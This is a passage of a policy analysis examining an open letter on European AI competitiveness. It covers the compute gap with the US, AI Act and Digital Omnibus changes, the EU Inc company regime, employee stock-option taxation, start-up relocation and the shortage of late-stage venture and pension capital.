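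Europe is also strong in AI research, although the most influential work is more concentrated in the United States and China. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index attributed about 15% of the world's AI publications in 2023 to Europe, behind China's 23%. American institutions contributed to 50 of that year's hundred most cited AI papers, and Chinese institutions to 34.

ElevenLabs, which investors valued at $11 billion in February 2026, is the clearest success among the specialised companies. DeepL sells to businesses around the world, although Google has offered a free alternative since 2006. Both found customers without having to build the largest general-purpose model.

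### Does the gap widen every quarter?

The signatories say twice that the gap is widening, but their letter gives no evidence for it. Whether the claim is true depends on whether "gap" means the difference between two amounts or their ratio.

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) includes a monthly series of AI computing capacity by region, starting in 2020. In January of that year the EU had 0.65 units on its scale and the United States had 7.26. By December the EU had 3.78 and the United States had 14.23. The American lead grew from 6.6 units to 10.5, but American capacity fell from eleven times the European total to less than four times. A handful of new machines could change the ratio this much because the totals were still small. At the end of 2020 the EU held almost 11% of the capacity in the series.

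Since then the ratio has also moved against Europe. Europe 2031 puts the continent's share at about 5% now, down from 6–7% in early 2025, but those two figures come from different methods, so part of the fall may not be real. The American trend has firmer support. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. Zafar (2026), in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, reports a similar number from Fouquet, whose view in June was that American buyers take 80% of advanced chips.

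Europe has to increase its purchases of AI computing power quickly just to keep its present share. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly 26% a quarter. European buyers would have to match that pace, and they do not seem to have done so. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reports an Oxford Economics analysis in which EU imports of AI-related hardware stayed flat over the last few years while American imports rose sharply from 2024. Newer chips do more work for the same money, so flat spending still buys some growth, but not 2.5-fold a year.

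The absolute gap has therefore almost certainly widened in every recent quarter. The relative gap has probably widened over the past two years, but the European estimates are too rough to show whether it widened "every quarter".

Based on a list of announced projects, Europe 2031 forecasts that the power demand of European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Despite this tenfold growth, Europe's share of world capacity would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just above 5% by 2031, roughly where it started. The forecast makes the generous assumption that companies will build most of what they have announced. It also includes Norway, with 9% of the European total in 2031, and the United Kingdom, which are both outside the EU.

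### Building models or using them

Many economists doubt that Europe should worry about this as much as the signatories do. Most of the gain from a new technology usually goes to the people who use it, and most countries that grew richer with computers did not make them. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, posed Europe's choice in the title of its 2024 paper, *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* Bruegel also pointed out that the EU's existing supercomputers, which governments wanted to expand for AI, were not suited to building AI models.

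Adopting AI raised output per worker in European firms by about 4% in the short run, without job losses, according to a Bank for International Settlements working paper cited by the Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank that favours European integration. Firms gained more if they also invested in software, data and training. If firms employing another fifth of Europe's workers adopted AI with the same result, average productivity would rise by about 0.8%, roughly a year's growth at Europe's recent pace, and no European company would have to train a frontier model. This estimate is crude because late adopters may gain less than early ones, though later systems are also more capable than those in the study.

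Trying to catch up would cost far more. Keynes cites an estimate that building a frontier model would cost the EU about €800 billion over three years, and treats the idea as a daydream. That is about 40% of the Commission's proposed budget for 2028–2034. Lovable, meanwhile, became one of Europe's most valuable start-ups while relying mainly on Anthropic's models.

The reply is that a company in Lovable's position can lose its main input because of a decision made in another country. Europeans have had several warnings. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Also in May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access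 to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

The most direct case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare described the episode as part of a wider American system of control over new models. Europe was not the target, but a firm that had built its product on one of the two models would still have lost access to it.

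Suppliers can also hold models back because of EU rules, as Meta said in 2024 that it would. This is the danger that most concerns the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank generally sceptical of regulation. Its *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, published in May 2026, warns that sovereignty rules could shut Europeans out of the best systems. The brief argues that the gap between those systems and the next-best ones is widening, so a European customer pushed towards a local substitute gives up more each year. But a widening gap would also strengthen the case for sovereignty, because the harm from losing access to the best models through an American decision would grow each year too.

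How much Europe should spend on protection depends on how likely a cut-off is and how good the fallback would be. Europe 2031 argues that holding a lot of computing power deters others from restricting access, but its example is a continent with half the world's total. Europe will not come close to that, and a share of 5% or 8% would deter nobody, though it could keep essential services running. An open-weight model, once downloaded, stays on its user's machines whatever its maker or a government later decides, and Large 4 is good enough for a lot of office work even though it scores far below the leaders. Running it for the whole continent would take a great many chips in Europe, which Europe would have to buy, mostly from American companies, before any cut-off.

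## Would simpler rules help European AI companies, and at what cost to safety and rights?

The letter's first priority covers two largely separate kinds of law. Digital law, such as the AI Act and the rules on personal data, limits what a company may build or sell. Company, employment and tax law determines how hard it is to set up a company and to hire and reward staff in several countries. Lawmakers could ease one without easing the other, and so far they have moved faster on digital law.

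### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act bans a short list of uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and leaves most AI systems almost untouched. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, some of which are built into regulated products such as medical devices, while others are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the stand-alone kind.

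The developer of a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them, check the training data for errors and bias, and keep technical records. The system must log its own operation and allow a person to overrule it. Before selling the system, the developer must set up a quality management system and show that the product meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the developer does this assessment itself. Customers also have duties. For example, an employer that uses such a system on its staff must tell them and assign someone competent to oversee it.

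Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. Developers must document the model, give those companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Mistral AI is one of very few European companies that train models near this scale, so relaxing these duties would mainly help American and Chinese developers. Lovable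 and other companies that build on those developers' models could lose out, because they would know less about the models they were buying.

The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, as the law firm Cooley points out. A founder who moves to Delaware but keeps European customers still has to comply, so the Act gives founders little reason to move.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

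The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers then separated the part on AI and hurried it through because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The new regulation took effect on 27 July.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
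| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
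| National "sandboxes", where firms test AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The new ban has therefore applied for three days. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes it in its notice *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The package that introduced the ban loosened other parts of the law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also gave developers more room to use sensitive personal data to detect bias and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) adds that it extended some exemptions to "small mid-caps", firms just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses.

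The 16 extra months are a relief for companies that sell hiring or credit software, especially since the technical standards were late. But these companies still have to prepare, and they must first work out whether their products count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on that question only in 2026, around the time the amendments were completed.

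The rest of the Digital Omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with laws on cookies, cybersecurity and access to industrial data. The Commission wants to create one portal for reporting cyber incidents, reduce the number of consent banners and merge several data laws into one. White & Case reported that Parliament and the Council of ministers were still negotiating these changes in the summer.

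The "ongoing review" that the signatories mention is the Digital Fitness Check, a separate exercise that the Commission opened along with the Omnibus. It examines how the EU's digital laws overlap and what they cost companies in combination, including the laws on online platforms, digital markets, data, cybersecurity and AI. The review changes no law by itself, and the signatories don't name any duty that they want removed through it.

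### One company for 27 countries

A company registered in one EU country can already sell in all the others, but hiring staff or opening an office there is harder. The company must register as an employer, run a local payroll and often set up a branch or subsidiary under local law. A German limited company needs a notary and €25,000 in share capital, half of it paid in before registration, and later sales of its shares also need a notary. The Commission counts more than 60 legal forms of company across the 27 countries and says this complexity can delay a company's launch by weeks or months, according to a notice reposted by the European Office of Cyprus (*EU Inc. proposal for unlocking the full potential of the Single Market*).

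On 18 March 2026 the Commission proposed EU Inc, its version of the 28th regime. Founders could register a company online within 48 hours for at most €100, with no minimum share capital (Hoeijmakers, 2026, *EU Inc*). They could transfer shares digitally without a notary. Registration would be valid throughout the EU, and the proposal included a fast way to close solvent companies and a procedure for winding up insolvent start-ups, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

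The signatories ask for more than the Commission proposed. They want a company to "incorporate once and operate under one set of rules in every member state". But according to the European Commission's *EU Inc*, national employment, social and tax laws continue to apply in full under the proposal, so even the original EU Inc. would have left founders with 27 labour laws alongside a single company law. The summary is hard to reconcile with the proposed stock option scheme, which would override national law on when tax is due, though not on how much.

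National governments then cut back the EU Inc. proposal. The Council of ministers adopted its position on 23 October. *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Council kept the quick, cheap registration but dropped the central register and the chapter on insolvency. Without these, a foreign investor would have to look up each company in its national register and work out under national law how much they could recover if the company failed. *Europe’s EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble* (Bologa, 2026) reports that governments also want their authorities to be able to challenge a company's choice of where to register.

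Notaries, who stood to lose fees, had warned of fraud if nobody checked founders' papers in advance. Trade unions worried that companies could avoid giving employees seats on their boards. In Germany, employees of larger companies elect some members of the supervisory board. Under the Council's version, the rules on these seats would generally follow the country of registration, so a company could register where employees have no right to them. Esther Lynch, who leads the European Trade Union Confederation, called the approach "a loophole factory for multinationals", EconoTimes reports. In November the German cabinet backed a bill that would give a large enough German workforce seats on the parent company's board, wherever the parent is registered.

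Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported in late October that the plan had also stalled in Parliament over workers' rights. Parliament had tentatively scheduled a vote for 12 November, but EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not mention EU Inc. among that session's main decisions. Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has a position, so the Commission will almost certainly miss its target of a deal by the end of 2026. The proposal at least needs only a qualified majority in the Council, because it is going through the ordinary legislative procedure. A similar plan for a European private company, proposed in 2008, needed unanimity, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

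The founders who campaigned for EU Inc. no longer want this version. Bologa reports that two founders' groups, which claim more than 26,000 signatories between them, asked von der Leyen at the Slush start-up conference in Helsinki in November to withdraw the proposal and start again. The open letter's signatories ask for a "true" 28th regime but don't say whether they would accept the Council's version as a first step.

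### A start-up with staff in Estonia, Germany and Belgium

Suppose a start-up based in Tallinn has ten employees there, ten in Munich and ten in Brussels. Founding it is easy because Estonia already lets people register companies online. Hiring in Germany and Belgium means following each country's rules on contracts, dismissal, social contributions and payroll tax, which EU Inc. would not change. EU Inc. would help if the founders wanted to set up a German subsidiary without a notary, or if an American investor preferred a standard European company to an Estonian one.

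Stock options show the differences most clearly. Suppose the company gives one engineer in each city a five-year option to buy shares for €20,000, their current value. Four years later the shares are worth €120,000, and all three engineers exercise their options, each gaining €100,000 on paper. They cannot sell the shares until two years after that, when another company buys the start-up at the same price.

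| Engineer in | When income tax on the option falls due | Approximate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | On selling the shares, if at least three years passed between receiving and exercising the option | €22,000, at a flat 22% |
| Munich | On exercising the option, unless the company qualifies for a deferral | €42,000, at a marginal rate of 42% |
| Brussels | On accepting the option | €1,800, at a marginal rate of 50% on a notional benefit of 18% of the shares' value |

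These figures leave out surcharges, local taxes and any separate tax on capital gains. The Brussels engineer pays the least by far but gets nothing back if the company fails. Without a deferral, the Munich engineer owes €42,000 on shares that nobody will buy yet. Since 2024, Germany has usually let staff defer this tax until they sell their shares, for up to 15 years. Their company must have fewer than 1,000 employees, be no more than 20 years old and meet certain financial limits. The law firm Littler still regards these limits as obstacles. Bologa writes that most employees in Europe owe tax before they exercise their options. That is true in Belgium, but tax is more commonly due when they exercise them.

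The proposed EU scheme would tax all three engineers only when they sold their shares, provided they waited at least 24 months before exercising their options, according to Global Workplace Insider's *The EU Inc and employee participation* (2026). The German engineer would gain most and the Estonian one hardly at all. The Belgian one could lose heavily, because the tax might be around €50,000 if Belgium treated the whole gain as salary. The scheme is optional, so the company could keep the Belgian rules for its Brussels staff, but it would then still have to run different plans in different countries. It also could not use the scheme for outside advisers, because, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out, only employees and board members are eligible.

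The Council would also limit the tax benefit to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in annual turnover when they issue the options. That headcount limit is stricter than Germany's. The Tallinn start-up could use the benefit for years, but would lose it for new options just as it became the kind of large European business the signatories want. OVHcloud would already be far too big to qualify.

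Parliament asked for more in July, when it adopted a resolution on the feasibility of a 28th tax regime by 366 votes to 192. The resolution called for an ambitious approach that included taxation, but it is not binding, and EU tax law still requires unanimity.

### Which data developers may use

The signatories make two data requests that are easy to confuse. They want more investment in open datasets, which anyone may use, and "legal certainty on the reuse of publicly available data", which includes most of the web.

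Open data from public bodies is the easier of the two. Since 2024, EU law has required governments to offer certain valuable datasets, such as maps, weather records and company registers, free of charge and in machine-readable form. Governments could release much more data this way without weakening anyone's rights. *What if the EU was really serious about AI*, from the American think tank CEPA, recommends enforcing the existing rules more rigorously and loosening privacy rules for AI.

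Using data from the web raises problems under both privacy and copyright law. The GDPR protects personal data even when people have posted it publicly. A developer that collects forum posts therefore needs a legal ground for using them, and asking millions of people for consent is impractical. Most developers rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to show that they have a lawful purpose, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. In their 2024 opinion, the privacy regulators left that judgement to be made case by case.

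The Digital Omnibus would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal ground for using personal data in AI, and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition. A clear rule on legitimate interest would give developers most of the certainty they ask for. The new definition could put some data outside the GDPR altogether and would probably start years of litigation over which companies can identify a person.

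A 2019 EU directive allows automated analysis of works that a developer can lawfully access. Universities and other research organisations may copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Companies may copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, and for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. However, websites express opt-outs in many different ways, and courts are still deciding how far the exception extends. In 2024 a court in Hamburg allowed a non-profit to copy a photograph while building a training dataset. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

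In this part of the letter, the signatories promise to respect privacy and security but don't mention authors. Lawmakers could create legal certainty by letting developers use any work, by requiring them to pay, or by agreeing on a standard way for authors to opt out. ElevenLabs and DeepL would prefer some of these options to others, and so would the voice actors and translators whose work products like theirs imitate.

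### Do the rules hold companies back?

Most estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021, when it was still a draft. Researchers working for the Commission listed the tasks a developer of a high-risk system would have to do, estimated the hours they would take and multiplied those hours by wages. The Commission concluded that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for the assessment. A company with no quality management system would have to build one, which would cost €193,000–330,000.

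The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with close ties to the American technology industry, predicted a cost of €31 billion over five years by applying the same research's highest estimate of extra cost, 17%, to AI investment across the economy. Researchers behind the original study objected that the 17% was meant for companies that had none of the required practices in place, and that the requirements covered only about a tenth of AI systems. Their objection is convincing, and €31 billion is much too high. But by their own figures, a quality management system costs a company of ten people almost as much as it costs a company of a thousand, which is a serious problem for small firms. Simpler paperwork could determine whether they enter a high-risk market at all.

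The Commission forecasts that the Digital Omnibus will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, or around €150 for each of the EU's roughly 33 million businesses. Some companies would save more than this average, but the savings would not close the gap in computing power.

In his 2024 report for the Commission on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi wrote that more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment. When the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, half expected the AI Act to slow innovation and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The Act was still a draft, and the founders had an interest in changing it. In Eurostat's surveys, firms that have considered AI but don't use it most often cite a lack of expertise, ahead of legal uncertainty and worries about data protection.

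The best evidence that EU digital rules do economic damage comes from the GDPR, because researchers can compare companies before and after it took effect in 2018. Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American firms. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data that users never knowingly gave, so the public may have lost less than these figures suggest. These studies make privacy law a more plausible constraint on AI developers than the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have not started.

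The law professor Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that Europe's divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent explain its weakness in technology better than digital regulation does. The timing supports her argument, because the United States already had eleven times the EU's AI computing capacity in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The economists Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem blame the high cost of laying off staff after a failed project, which makes risky projects less attractive to large European companies. If they are right, the most valuable reform would be in employment law, which EU Inc. leaves to national governments.

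The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has similar priorities. It lists a single capital market and more computing power among its immediate actions and puts the 28th regime in a later group. On this evidence, simpler rules would help small developers of high-risk systems and companies with staff in several countries, but would do little for a company that lacks chips or large investors.

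### What people could lose

Many objections to the Digital Omnibus concern people who never chose to use an AI system. A bank customer whose loan application is refused by an algorithm will wait until December 2027 for protection that was due in August 2026. The delay will also matter after December 2027, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Every system that a company launches during the extra 16 months can qualify for this exemption. Public authorities must eventually make older systems comply, but private companies may not have to.

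The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* reports that, days before the Commission published the package, 127 civil society organisations warned it would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. The final AI amendments were milder than the warning suggested. They postponed the high-risk duties without abolishing them, left the rules for general-purpose models in place and added a ban. The warning fits the proposed GDPR changes better, since a narrower definition of personal data would permanently weaken people's rights over their data.

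CAIML's *An open letter on the urgent need to regulate digital technologies*, an academic appeal, describes the EU's rules as possibly one of the last defences worldwide against the concentrated political and economic power of technology companies. If so, weakening them would also harm people outside Europe, because global companies sometimes adopt one standard for every market. But the EU can only influence products that companies want to sell there, and developers have held some models back from Europe.

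Competition can shorten safety testing of the most advanced models. A developer that spends two more months looking for dangerous behaviour releases its model two months later than a rival that does not. A legal duty to test reduces this disadvantage because it applies to every company selling in the EU. Governments also have an incentive to favour weaker rules once they support a national champion. In 2023, France, home to Mistral AI, and Germany, home to its then rival Aleph Alpha, opposed binding rules for the most advanced models. If the EU put billions into European developers, as The54 want, more governments would have a stake in lenient supervision.

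The signatories accept that simplification has limits. "We must always protect human safety and fundamental rights," they write, but this "cannot mean burying our innovators in bureaucracy". Almost everyone in the debate could agree with both statements, but a duty that protects one person can be bureaucracy to another. For example, keeping a log of an algorithm's decisions costs the developer money, but a rejected job applicant may need that log to prove discrimination.

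The letter does not say whether safety tests and incident reports for the most powerful models should remain compulsory. It also does not address bias checks for hiring software, authors' right to refuse the use of their work, or employees' seats on company boards. A government could therefore cite the letter in support of abolishing any of these, or of keeping them all and only shortening the forms.

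## Why do European start-ups go abroad for money, and what would keep them?

Simpler rules do little for a company that cannot find large investors. The letter's second priority addresses this problem. The signatories write that "too many Europeans either immediately found companies in the US, or move there" in later funding rounds. They have a strong case for Europe's most valuable start-ups, but most others stay, and nearly all of those that leave keep part of the business in Europe.

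### How many leave, and when

The largest recent study, *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. It looked at European start-ups that had raised venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young, risky companies in return for shares. Between 3.3% and 4.3% of them had moved abroad. Science|Business reports that the sample contained almost 17,000 companies, so about 560 to 730 had left. Almost three-quarters of those went to the United States and 7% to the United Kingdom.

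Studies of more successful companies find higher rates. *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), from the European Investment Bank (EIB), repeats the Draghi report's estimate that about 10% of EU scale-ups move abroad. An older study by Mind the Bridge, an innovation consultancy, found 14%.

| Group of European companies | Share that moved abroad |
|---|---|
| Start-ups without venture capital | 0.3–0.5% |
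| Start-ups with venture capital | 3.3–4.3% |
| Scale-ups | 10–14% |
| "Unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion), 2008–2021 | Nearly 30% |

The rate rises with success partly because American investors pick the most promising companies. But moving also brings in money. Mind the Bridge found that companies with headquarters abroad and operations at home raised 30% more on average than those that stayed. Some of the unicorns may have grown that large because they left, so the 30% doesn't show how many Europe would have had if everyone had stayed.

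Start-ups that "move" abroad often keep part of their business at home. American funds like to invest under laws they know, and some insist that a start-up set up a new parent company in Delaware. The shareholders swap their shares in the European company for shares in the American one, which then owns the European business. This doesn't require any staff to move. Domnick and colleagues found that 97% of the venture-backed companies that relocated kept some operations at home, though about three-quarters of the chief executives did move. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the European Innovation Council, the EU's main funder of innovative start-ups, told Science|Business that there were "a lot of urban legends" about the exodus.

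In a partial move, engineers may stay in Warsaw or Lisbon, but strategic decisions, patents and much of the eventual profit go to the American parent. The move can still help the home country if the company would otherwise have run out of money. Small countries are the most exposed. Romania lost 14.9% of its venture-backed start-ups and Lithuania lost 7.7%, compared with 1.9% in Italy and Spain.

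The signatories' account of when companies leave is less certain. Domnick and colleagues found that companies often move in their first years, when they are raising small sums. A large new European fund for late rounds would come too late to keep those companies, unless founders leave early because they expect to need American money later.

The other half of the signatories' claim is that Europeans start their companies in the United States. None of these studies counts those founders, and their companies appear in the data as American. The best-known example is Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, which three French founders started in New York in 2016. When Nvidia bought it this year, Crunchbase, a database of start-up investment, listed the deal as the largest purchase of a North American start-up in the third quarter.

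For the EIB study, consultants interviewed founders and executives of companies that had moved, and used 71 of the interviews. The main reason interviewees gave for moving was access to the markets and funding they needed to grow. They also mentioned flexible rules, international talent and experienced sales staff. Many said they would have preferred to stay if Europe had removed certain barriers. The consultants did not interview a comparison group of companies that stayed, so the study cannot show which of these reasons distinguish companies that moved from those that did not. It does suggest that money alone would not keep every company, since one with American customers has a reason to move its sales team however much it can raise in Europe.

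### A gap that grows with the size of the round

Europe's shortage of capital is mostly a shortage of very large investments. Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) breaks down the venture capital that AI companies raised in 2025. Dealroom generally treats rounds below $15 million as early, those up to $100 million as "breakout" and anything larger as late.

| Stage | Europe | United States | American total divided by European |
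|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 |
| Breakout | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12 |

Foreign investors supplied 17% of the money in European companies' early funding rounds and 58% in their late ones. Prosus is a technology investor and would gain from some of the reforms the report recommends, but this difference is too large to be explained by how the data were presented.

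The funding gap between American and European start-ups has grown in 2026, even though European start-ups are having a very good year. *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026) reports the annual figures of Atomico, a London venture capital firm. Atomico expects European technology start-ups of all kinds to raise $81 billion this year, 62% more than in 2025. American ones raised $450 billion in the first nine months, 7.4 times the European total for the same period, compared with 3.4 times in 2017.

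OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the American lead. OpenAI raised $110 billion in the first quarter and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second (Dina, 2026, *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*). Without those two rounds, American start-ups would have raised about 4.5 times as much as European ones. In the third quarter, when neither company raised a comparable sum, North American AI companies raised $61 billion, just over three times the $18.8 billion that European ones raised.

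Europe's own total is also concentrated, with four companies taking close to 40% of the $25 billion that its start-ups raised that quarter. Mistral AI's €3 billion was the largest venture round any European company has ever raised, and it made up almost three-quarters of the French total. The British data-centre company Nscale came next with $3.36 billion. Britain, which is outside the EU, took 30% of the European total that quarter and almost half in the figures used in Euronews' *Which European countries are winning the tech funding race?* (2026).

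American investors are coming to Europe as well as drawing companies away from it. In *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe*, Krudy cites data from the research company PitchBook that put American firms' share of the $58.7 billion invested in European start-ups so far this year at 70%. That share may be too high, because PitchBook often counts the full value of any round that includes an American investor. Even so, it is now easier than the signatories imply for a founder to raise American money without leaving Europe. European start-ups still depend on American investors, who could withdraw if share prices in the United States fell sharply.

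### Why late rounds need large funds

Most venture investments fail or disappoint. Insurance Europe's *Venture Capital Investments for Insurers* gives a rule of thumb that, of ten investments in the earliest rounds, seven fail, two earn a moderate return, and one may produce most of the fund's profit. Funds therefore spread their money over many companies and usually limit how much they put into any one.

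If a fund can put at most 10% of its money into one company, a €200 million fund can invest up to €20 million. That is enough to lead a breakout round but only a small part of a round like Mistral's. Even €1 billion funds could invest only €100 million each, so Mistral would have needed thirty of them investing the maximum. A company that needs hundreds of millions for AI chips goes to the few investors able to provide that much, and most of those are American.

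European funds are not growing fast enough to replace foreign investors. According to the *2025 Annual European Venture Report* (Rajan, 2026), 2025 was the most constrained year on record for raising new funds in Europe. European start-ups were receiving more money even as European venture firms struggled to raise it.

Late-stage investors also need a way to get their money back, usually by selling shares on a stock exchange or selling the whole company. European exchanges are shallower than American ones, and large European firms buy fewer start-ups. Domnick and colleagues therefore recommend more acquisitions by European companies, a remedy the signatories leave out.

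Governments have tried to create larger funds directly. The Swedish firm EQT manages the Commission's €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which an investor quoted by S&P Global (2026) hopes will reduce reliance on American capital. The entire fund would pay for fewer than two funding rounds the size of Mistral's. The EIB group plans a €15 billion "fund of funds" that would invest in private venture funds. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) says this could unlock up to €80 billion.

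### Why pension funds and insurers stay away

European pension funds manage more than €3 trillion and hold only about 0.12% of it in venture and growth capital, according to Pensions for Purpose's *Venture & growth capital in Europe*. Atomico (2026) puts the share much lower, at 0.01%, probably because it counts only new investment in a year. Atomico says that matching the American rate, which is three times higher, could bring European companies an extra $210 billion over a decade. That total is hard to reconcile with the rates. On $10 trillion of pension assets, going from 0.01% to 0.03% would add $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over the decade, so reaching $210 billion would require each extra pension dollar to attract roughly nine more from other investors.

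Because national pension systems differ, pension money is also spread very unevenly. The Netherlands holds just under 60% of all workplace pension assets in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), according to European Pensions' *European occupational pension assets near €3trn despite market shifts*. Dutch assets equal about 143% of the country's annual output, compared with 9% in Italy. A plan to fund European start-ups from pension savings would therefore rely largely on Dutch savings.

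Insurers have more money, but they have promised much of it to customers. Customers with guaranteed life policies expect payment on a particular date, whereas a venture fund can take more than ten years to return its investors' money and loses value on paper at first. The standard EU capital charge for shares in unlisted companies is 49%, so an insurer that puts €100 million into a venture fund must hold roughly €49 million of its own capital against it, before any allowance for diversification. The charge can fall to 22% for shares that an insurer commits to hold for the long term, and revised rules that apply from January 2027 make it easier to qualify for the lower charge.

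Fund size is also part of the reason institutions don't invest in European venture funds. A large insurer wants to invest at least tens of millions of euros at a time, because checking a small fund takes almost as much work as checking a large one. But €50 million would be a quarter of a €200 million fund, which is more than a cautious insurer wants to own. The lack of institutional money in turn helps keep the funds small.

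Although it lobbies for insurers, Insurance Europe puts less weight on the capital charge than on Europe's weak market for late funding rounds and stock listings. It lists the charge as one constraint but welcomes the revised rules. It also admits that a significant part of insurers' venture investment goes outside Europe, where they expect better returns. Looser rules could therefore speed up the flow of European savings to California.

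### What moving 1% would do

EIOPA (2026), the EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, values insurers' private investments at €1.185 trillion, a little over 11% of their assets. Their total assets are therefore about €10.5 trillion. Workplace pension funds hold another €2.9 trillion. One per cent of the combined €13.4 trillion is €134 billion.

Venture funds collect their investors' money over several years. If they collected the €134 billion evenly over five years, European scale-ups would get about €27 billion a year. The table compares that with four possible measures of need, using approximate exchange rates.

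| Yearly need | Amount | What €27 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing foreign investors in Europe's late AI rounds, at 2025 levels | €6 billion | More than four times the need |
| All venture capital for European start-ups in 2026 | €70 billion | About two-fifths |
| Matching American late AI rounds, at 2025 levels | An extra €115 billion | Less than a quarter |
| The extra investment that the Draghi report calls for across the EU economy | €750–800 billion | Between 3% and 4% |

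A 1% shift would let many good companies grow without American investors, but it would be far too little to finance a European OpenAI and its rivals. The money would run out after five years unless institutions committed more or early investments paid off. Adding €27 billion a year to a €70 billion market would also push up the price of shares in the few companies ready for the money, which would lower savers' returns.

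The calculation also treats all insurance assets as available, but customers choose the investments for some policies, and insurers with thin reserves could not take the risk. Dutch pension funds would supply about €17 billion of the total, though Dutch workers might question why they should finance start-ups in Munich.

An individual saver would have little to gain or lose. Someone with a €100,000 pension pot would have €1,000 in start-ups, and would lose 1% of the pot if they all failed. If the investment earned 10% a year after fees, instead of the 5% it might earn elsewhere, the saver would be about €960 better off after ten years. High fees or badly chosen funds could easily wipe out that gain. The risk grows if politicians set the share much higher or decide which companies get the money.

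### The record of national schemes

France has the longest experience with the approach the signatories recommend. In 2019 the government persuaded 21 French institutions to promise €6 billion over three years for technology funds, according to the French Treasury's *The Tibi initiative phase 2 and perspectives* (2024). The scheme is named after Philippe Tibi, the economist who proposed it. Participation is voluntary, and the institutions choose among funds that the state has approved.

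By March 2025 the participants had invested €12.5 billion, or about €2.5 billion a year, according to the French Treasury's *Tibi initiative* (2025). If every EU country did as much in proportion to its economy, the total would be around €16 billion a year, well over half the amount in the 1% example. Of the 37 investors, 23 were insurers or mutual societies and only two were pension funds, as expected in a country with so little pension money to invest.

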